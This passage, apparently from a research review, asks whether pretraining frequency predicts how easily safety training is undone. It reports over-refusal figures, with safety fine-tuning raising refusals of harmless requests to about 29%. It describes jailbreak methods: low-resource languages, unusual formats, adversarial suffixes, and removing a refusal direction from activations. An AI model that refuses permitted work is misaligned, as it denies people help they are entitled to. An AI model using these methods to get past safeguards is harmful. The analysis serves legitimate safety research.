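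### How quickly the lost rules and languages return

Luo and colleagues measured relearning by taking copies of the model from different points in fine-tuning and training them on the full grammar again. They counted the training steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules used, and compared this count with that of a network starting from random weights.

When a copy had stopped using the deleted rules but still represented them, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them. This advantage was greatest at the top of the tree and shrank with further fine-tuning, until in the last copy it remained only for the root rules. The copies never had this advantage at the bottom level, because a new network learns those rules in very few steps, while a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression.

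This test used a single run. Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. How fast a behaviour returns therefore depends on more than whether the representations survive.

The team found a similar pattern in a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on 3.3 billion tokens of text that switched at random between English and French. They fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal activity still differed between coherent and shuffled French sentences until about step 100. When the team resumed training on both languages, the copy saved at step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Copies saved from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much training to write French as a model trained only on English.

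A thousand steps, about 33 million tokens or 1% of the pretraining text, removed most of the advantage that roughly 1.6 billion tokens of French had given the model. Pretraining frequency can't explain the difference between these copies, which came from the same pretrained model. But the later copies had also suppressed French more strongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of representation.

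Removing English instead of French gave similar results, as did replacing French with Turkish, but each variation had only one fine-tuning run. Two released coding models that were fine-tuned to drop certain formatting habits showed the two timescales only in some cases. It is therefore unclear how long a large model's representations would last under ordinary safety training.

### Were the more frequent rules harder to suppress?

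Each sequence in the four-level grammar uses eight rules at the bottom level, four and two at the middle levels, and one at the root. Each level has 144 rules, so a particular bottom rule appears about once every 18 sequences and a particular root rule about once every 144. The model stopped using the deleted bottom rules first and the deleted root rules last. Taken alone, this order suggests that frequent content is easier to suppress, the opposite of what the frequency account predicts.

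However, the fine-tuning data have the same tree structure, so they contain eight times as many examples of the new, narrower choice of rules at the bottom as at the root. This alone could explain why the model adapted faster at the bottom.

Luo and colleagues give a different explanation, based on how strongly a token depends on the hidden symbol above it. A bottom rule produces tokens directly, while the root affects them only through three more rounds of random choices, which weaken the dependence. They find that if fine-tuning keeps $k$ rules per symbol, the time needed to suppress the deleted rules at level $\ell$ grows as $k^{\ell/2}$. The table compares this formula with the number of times each level's rules appear.

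| Levels in the grammar | Rules kept per symbol | Bottom-rule uses per root-rule use | Suppression time at the root relative to the bottom, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 2 of 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 4 | 6 |

Within each grammar size, the relative time at which suppression began shifted as the formula predicts. It should have stayed the same if only the number of uses mattered, so the strength of the link seems to matter separately from the count. The formula is approximate because it assumes few of the rules remain. The argument behind it strictly applies only to the bottom level, and the team calls the formula's success at higher levels an open problem.

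These results don't directly test the frequency account, because all the rules within a level were equally common. A direct test would make some rules more common than others at the same level during pretraining, while keeping the fine-tuning data the same. In the slow phase, though, representations at the bottom three levels began to decay at about the same time, even though their rules appeared eight, four and two times per sequence, so greater frequency didn't visibly make them last longer.

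### Recognising harm and refusing

The wrapper idea also fits safety training. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) created artificial instructions that pair a task with an object, since only the combination can be unsafe. Designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb isn't. The researchers trained small models to follow these instructions and then applied three kinds of safety training.

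For each input, they compared the network's activity $a$ with the average activity on unsafe and safe inputs:

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_{\text{safe}} \rVert .$$

The measure is positive if the network's activity is closer to the safe average. Safety training pushed safe and unsafe inputs apart, and stronger methods pushed them further apart. Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed the same separation. In the small models, the change in the weights, $\Delta W$, was nearly at right angles to what the existing weights did and had almost no effect on safe inputs. Adding a larger multiple of $\Delta W$ made the model trained with the weakest method more resistant to jailbreaks.

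Successful jailbreaks produced activity much like that of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ barely affected them. One kind of attack used tasks that the models had learned in pretraining but that were missing from safety training, although safety training had covered other tasks with the same function. A real-world equivalent would be a harmful request in another language. This vulnerability depends on the gap between what the model learned in pretraining and what safety training covered. Requests in a less common language could easily fall into that gap, provided the model has seen enough of the language to understand them.

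Refusal may also depend on a very small part of the network's activity, as Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They subtracted a chat model's average activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones to get a direction $r$. They then removed that direction from the activity $x$ at every layer and every token:

$$x \leftarrow x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x),$$

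where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Without this change, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With it, they largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ instead made them refuse harmless requests.

If refusals on every topic share this direction, a failure in it should affect common and rare topics alike.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found whole families of directions that can control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear or impossible requests. Yet steering along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core shared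 by all refusals, with features specific to each kind mainly affecting style. Different topics could therefore lose their safeguards at different speeds, but none of this work compares the strength of a topic's refusal with its frequency in pretraining.

*Minionese* also describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that networks represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks look like safe inputs, but the two teams measured activity at different positions. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the instruction and refusal just after it, whereas Jain and colleagues measured mostly as the model produced its output, where the refusal signal may be stronger. Cao and colleagues found a difference between the two positions Zhao and colleagues studied in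 fine-tuned models, which fits this explanation.

### How frequency affects what the network encodes

All of these experiments start from content the network has already learned. Frequency more clearly affects how the network encodes that content during learning.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 kinds of fact, such as countries' capitals and the instruments that musicians play. For each kind, they looked for a single linear formula that could stand in for the network's own computation,

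$$o \approx Ws + b,$$

where $s$ is the internal activity for the subject (Miles Davis), $o$ is the activity that produces the answer (trumpet), and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every musician. To test a formula, they used it to edit the activity for one subject and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer, for example by saying that Miles Davis played the guitar.

The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the pretraining text, and at 0.66 with mentions of the subject alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. This held regardless of how far pretraining had gone when the count passed that level. Some kinds of fact had good linear formulas at lower counts, so high frequency isn't necessary.

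These thresholds don't fully explain why common facts are harder to unlearn. In Krishnan and colleagues' OLMo-7B experiment, even the rare capitals typically had well over 1,000 co-occurrences, yet they were easier to unlearn than the common ones. Frequency must therefore have some effect beyond getting a fact past the threshold, perhaps by giving the model more ways to retrieve the fact.

*Natural Ungrokking* examines whether a network keeps what it learns during pretraining. The name refers to grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also predicted the reverse, that a network would lose such a rule if trained further on too few examples.

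In the newer work, an 11.5-million-parameter model learned from web text to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". It got 94% of such test items right by step 925 but almost none by step 3,500, although the mix of training text hadn't changed. A general preference for "he" had outweighed the rule of matching the pronoun to the name, so the model still continued "Tom cried because" correctly.

Across corpora, frequency predicted whether the rule survived. In a collection of children's stories, "she" closely followed a girl's name or similar cue 1.67 times per 1,000 tokens, and the rule survived in all nine training runs. In the web corpus, such examples were too rare for the researchers' method to count, and the rule did not survive in any of nine runs.

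The two corpora differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the stories. In one experiment, they changed "an" to "a" before words that start with a vowel, at several rates, and trained new models on each version.

| Correct examples per incorrect example | Final accuracy on "an" |
|---|---|
| 23.4 | 96% |
| 0.92 | 67% |
| 0.47 | 49% |
| 0.32 | 29% |
| 0.11 | 13% |
| 0 | 0% |

This is a clear dose effect within one corpus, but each edit turned a correct example into an incorrect one. It therefore shows the effect of relative frequency among competing patterns, not the effect of filtering text out. In a similar experiment with pronouns, the mildest edit left about equal numbers of right and wrong examples and didn't reliably destroy the rule.

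Adding examples didn't have the opposite effect. The researchers added sentences with girls' names and "she" to the web corpus, up to three times as often as they appear in the stories, and trained new models from scratch. None had a working rule at the end of training. Concentrating the examples before the usual point of collapse also failed, although one model followed the rule until the extra examples stopped. The added names were different from those in the test, so the models may have learned the names without learning the rule. Because the models were new, the experiment doesn't measure how easily a model relearns something it has lost.

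The researchers couldn't predict the frequency at which a rule begins to fail, either. They expected rules to survive better when they had more support relative to the competing pattern, but the rank correlation was +0.8 in one web setting and −0.5 in the other two, partly because their counting method missed many examples. The pronoun rule also survived better in larger public models, and it didn't collapse in those with 410 million parameters or more.

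A classifier predicted the gender of the name from the network's activity at the point where the network had to choose a pronoun. It was right about 95% of the time in the models trained on stories. In those trained on web text, its accuracy stayed between 50% (chance) and 64%, even while the model was choosing the right pronoun. Luo and colleagues found that a behaviour could disappear while its representation remained strong. In the web-text models, the rule worked for a while even though its representation was barely detectable, and then competition from more common text displaced it.

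### Rival or route?

During pretraining, frequency seems to act by shaping how the network represents what it learns, so representation looks more like part of the frequency explanation than a rival to it. Facts that often appear together tend to get simple encodings. The pronoun rule got a clear encoding only where the text often supported it, and more 4chan text seemed to make toxicity less entangled with other features.

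Pretraining frequency and the network's representation can diverge after pretraining. Copies of the bilingual model were pretrained on the same amount of French, but their ability to recover it depended on how much English training followed. Measuring the network can capture such later changes, which a corpus count misses, so representation is likely to be more useful than frequency for predicting how quickly something returns, even if frequency originally produced the representation.

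If frequency acts only through representation, two facts that are encoded equally well should return equally fast, regardless of how often each appears in the corpus. Researchers should be able to find such pairs, because frequency leaves about a third of the variation in Merullo and colleagues' measure unexplained (the correlation is 0.82). They would need a finer measure than a threshold, because a threshold would show the common capitals as no better encoded than the rare ones.

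Even if this test succeeded, the frequency account could still be wrong about suppression. Safety training can suppress content more easily when the model represents it clearly, as preference training on the 4chan models suggests. Krishnan and colleagues, however, found that common facts are harder to unlearn, perhaps because many wordings can elicit a common fact and unlearning blocks only some of them. Higher frequency could therefore make some kinds of content easier to suppress and others harder.

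## Jailbreak tests on released models

The most direct test of the frequency account would be to take a released model with a public pretraining corpus, count how often the corpus mentions each harmful subject, and check whether jailbreaks succeed more often on frequently mentioned subjects. No published study seems to have done this for OLMo, Pythia (an older family of open models) or any other model.

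*Infini-gram mini* (2025) and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describe ways to search training corpora for exact text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used a public index of Dolma to look for training text that influences how much confidence OLMo models express in their answers. The same method would work for studying jailbreaks.

Whether pretraining frequency predicts jailbreak success is hard to test on released models, partly because few developers publish their training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight recent open models, and only four of them, one Olmo and three from the Swiss Apertus family, have public training data. Safety training is also uneven across subjects, so a researcher would have to count how often each subject appears in the safety data as well as in the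 pretraining text.

Graders are a third obstacle, because they usually check whether a model complied, not whether its answer was right. Different graders also identify different subjects as a model's weakest. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) used two automatic graders to score answers to 585 requests for political harms, such as propaganda and surveillance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worst on falsifying history with one grader (21.9, against 5.7 on censorship) and worst on censorship with the other (19.5, against 13.8 on falsifying history), so no corpus count could predict both rankings.

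### Twenty-five corpora with the same safety training

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to the missing study, but it compares whole corpora instead of subjects. The team started from one-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different corpora, with three runs per corpus. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which made 150 models. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a grader recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. The team then measured how well these per-prompt rates agreed between pairs of models.

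| What the two models share, besides safety training | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Corpus and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Corpus only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

If safety training failed mainly on the subjects a corpus mentions most, models pretrained on different corpora should fail on noticeably different prompts. Changing the corpus lowered the correlation by only 0.03, while repeating pretraining on the same corpus with a new random seed lowered it by 0.17.

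This is evidence against a strong effect of frequency, but it doesn't rule out an effect common to all 25 corpora. A subject that is common in one large text corpus is probably common in the others too, so such an effect would raise every correlation in the table and go undetected.

The corpus mattered more for how often models broke overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation in that rate, with a wide uncertainty range (12% to 70%). Chang and colleagues did not count harmful text in the corpora, so any difference between the corpora could be the cause. They also found that testing one model per corpus ranked two corpora in the wrong order 23% of the time. Comparing two released models trained on different corpora would be at least as unreliable, since their safety training also differs.

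The timing of the text may also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one pretraining run that differ only in their last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total. According to Chang and colleagues' summary, the branches refused similarly after instruction training but differently after identical preference training. A difference of that size in the text would barely change a count over the whole corpus.

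The 150 models could still provide a good test of the frequency account. In 1,212 of the prompts, one of 300 harmful requests appears inside one of 91 jailbreak templates. The corpora and the prompt-by-prompt results are public, so researchers could count how often the subject of each request appears in each of the 25 corpora, then check whether the same request succeeds more often in models that saw more text about it. Because every model had the same safety training, uneven refusal data couldn't produce a false effect.

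### Which subjects fail most

Without a jailbreak, rates of unsafe replies differ between subjects roughly as the frequency account predicts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports unsafe replies to 1.6% of plain requests about violent crimes and 3.7% about weapons of mass harm, but to 17.7% for hate and 20.3% for sexual content. Hateful and sexual text is surely more common on the web than instructions for such weapons. However, developers have good reason to train hardest against the most serious harms, which would produce the same order.

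Jailbreaks removed much of the difference. With them, the rates for all subjects lay between 14.8% and 22.7%, so the gap between the safest and least safe subjects shrank from about 19 points to 8. This fits the shallow-alignment account. If rare subjects were much harder to bring back, more of the gap should have survived. (The rate for sexual content actually fell, to 17.7%, so a jailbreak can also get in its own way.)

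Results from other tests track pretraining frequency less closely. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and used a language model to write reworded versions in 60 languages, including English. The table shows how often four of the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Subject | Olmo 3.1 32B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
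| Cybercrime | 19.2% | 24.9% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Misinformation | 17.0% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Chemical and biological | 14.1% | 18.2% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Harassment and bullying | 6.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% |

In every model, requests about chemical and biological harm succeeded more often than requests about abuse, although abuse is far more common on the web than chemical weapons. In a second set of prompts, erotic content was the largest category but among the hardest to elicit, with a success rate of 2.3% for Olmo, compared with 29.7% for digital crimes. Some developers filter sexual text out of their corpora, so here too it would be better to count how often such text appears than to guess.

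*A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) proposes that Llama 2 is vulnerable to jailbreaks on misinformation because fake news is common online. But the paper tested only ten questions per subject and didn't count how often fake news appears in the pretraining corpus.

Pandey and colleagues' results by period and place are just as mixed. Models complied more with requests about the 21st century or the time before 1900 than with those about the 20th century, and more with requests about Latin America, the United States and Britain. Frequency might explain the results for the 21st century and the United States, but it does not easily explain why models complied more with requests about the years before 1900 than with those about the 20th century. The dataset mentions each country only about five times on average, so the geographic pattern may be partly chance.

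Safeguards probably explain more of the differences between models than pretraining frequency does. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks on cybersecurity subjects succeeded 9.24% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, but only 0.28% and 1.17% against two Claude Fable models. Anthropic doesn't publish its corpora, but a gap of up to 33-fold between models from one company is more likely to come from their safeguards than from how much text about hacking each model saw. Attacks on child safety also succeeded at least 5% of the time against each of the three models, though it is very unlikely to be among the most common harmful subjects in their pretraining text.

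### Languages and the coverage gap

Unusual formats and rare languages are harder for the frequency account to explain, because they make jailbreaks easier despite being uncommon in pretraining. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found that safety-trained models often failed when a harmful request came in an unusual format. They attributed this to a gap between what pretraining covers and what safety training covers, which Jain and colleagues later tested in small models. Also in 2023, Yong and colleagues found that translating a request into a language with little text online could get past a refusal.

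Current models differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers. The table shows the rates that Neuwinger and colleagues found in a few of the languages they tested.

| Language | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| French | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Chinese | 3.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Greek | 24.4% | 10.2% | 0.3% |
| Bengali | 25.1% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
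| Albanian | 25.8% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Amharic | 7.8% | 9.6% | 0.6% |

Olmo is the clearest case of a coverage gap. Its safeguards hold in English and mostly in other widely used languages, but fail in languages it can read that its safety training presumably barely covered. The lower rate in Amharic makes sense if the model's Amharic is too poor for it to follow the request or write a harmful answer. But Hausa, which also has little text online, has a rate of 21.8%, so the rates don't follow a clear order, and nobody has compared them with the amount of each language in Olmo's public corpus.

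A training experiment supports the coverage explanation more directly. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. Unsafe answers to the HarmBench requests fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, then to 2.9% after preference training. The pretraining was the same throughout, so each language's share of the corpus can't explain the improvement. Across the models they trained, the gains were nearly as large in languages missing from the new data, so developers may not need to cover every language.

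Part of the gain came from the same Olmo model refusing more requests in general. Before fine-tuning, it refused 2.7% of harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones. It refused 28.4% of them after fine-tuning and 19.8% after preference training.

Neuwinger and colleagues built each prompt in the same dataset from a sentence with blanks, which they filled with up to five sets of names or things. Most unsafe answers came from sentences that drew them with some fillings but not others, so the thing named matters. Prompts with local names, such as those of a country's own extremist groups, drew unsafe answers about as often as prompts with the same wording and generic terms. Many local names must be rarer in pretraining text, which suggests that rarity gives little protection, but counting how often each filling appears in Olmo's corpus would be a better test.

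### Unlearning that spreads to other subjects

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* that unlearning harmful answers on one subject greatly helps suppress them on others. This would be unexpected if each subject had its own store of knowledge and its own resistance to suppression. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to unlearn harmful answers to 100 requests and to give refusals instead, mixing in 1,000 harmless dialogues. They then tested it on 100 different harmful requests, using ten hand-written jailbreaks not used in training.

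| Training | Jailbreak success on new requests | Refusals of harmless but alarming questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| Refusals added | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Refusals and unlearning | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Circuit breaking | 3.9% | 5.2% |

Training models to refuse helped little, because a jailbreak changes how the network represents a request, though it changes the harmful answer much less. Zhang and colleagues found that answers to different harmful requests produce similar internal activity and share phrases and steps, such as using a false identity, so training against some of these answers also suppresses others.

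The model probably didn't forget anything about the new subjects. Its perplexity on harmful answers about them rose from 1.7 to about 589,000. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between, and Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of only about 128,000 tokens, so the model predicted these answers worse than random guessing would. Ignorance can't explain that, since the answers are mostly ordinary English, so the training must have taught the model to avoid them. The model also gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics, such as how a city's water supply works.

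The tendency to give harmful answers therefore seems to be common to many subjects. Pretraining frequency may well affect what a model knows about each subject, but if training on 100 answers can shut off the tendency even for subjects those answers never mention, we can't learn much about the tendency by counting how often each subject appears in the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning would bring the harmful answers back, but Deeb and Roger's relearning results suggest that it might.

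The suppression spread less well to open-ended requests. An attack that keeps rewriting its prompt still succeeded 15% of the time on the new requests, often by asking for something like a persuasive article in support of a false claim. Such an article can be written in many more ways than the steps for making a particular device. This resembles the theorem of Su and colleagues, in which the number of different harmful answers matters rather than the number of copies. The variety of possible answers may be another reason why misinformation does badly in benchmarks. But text about common subjects tends to be more varied, so variety and frequency would be hard to separate without counting both.

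### Compliance and correctness

There is much stronger evidence that pretraining frequency predicts whether a model's answers are correct. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data. Accuracy rose with the number of documents across several datasets and model sizes, and they found evidence that the relationship is causal. A survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, treats the loss and distortion of rare knowledge as a continuing problem. A jailbroken model should therefore make more mistakes about an obscure toxin than about a well-known drug, even if it is equally willing to discuss both.

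Most of the figures above can't show this, because they measure whether a model complied, not how good its answer was. Chang and colleagues counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal, and Neuwinger and colleagues counted unsafe compliance. *HarmProfile* (2026) cites two studies of answer quality. Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered it by up to 92%, depending on the attack, and Mei and colleagues found that many apparent successes were made up and of no practical use.

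A grader that checks accuracy wouldn't solve this by itself because, as in the fine-tuning studies, better answers on common subjects could be mistaken for weaker safeguards. Researchers could score compliance and accuracy separately. They could also apply the same jailbreaks to harmless questions about equally common and equally rare facts, to measure how much the jailbreak itself reduces accuracy.

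Correctness also matters more for some subjects than others. An article full of invented claims is still useful to someone who wants misinformation, while a chemical synthesis with one wrong step may be worthless. Olmo's 17.0% on misinformation is probably close to its rate of usable answers, but its 14.1% on chemical and biological requests could include many answers that wouldn't work.
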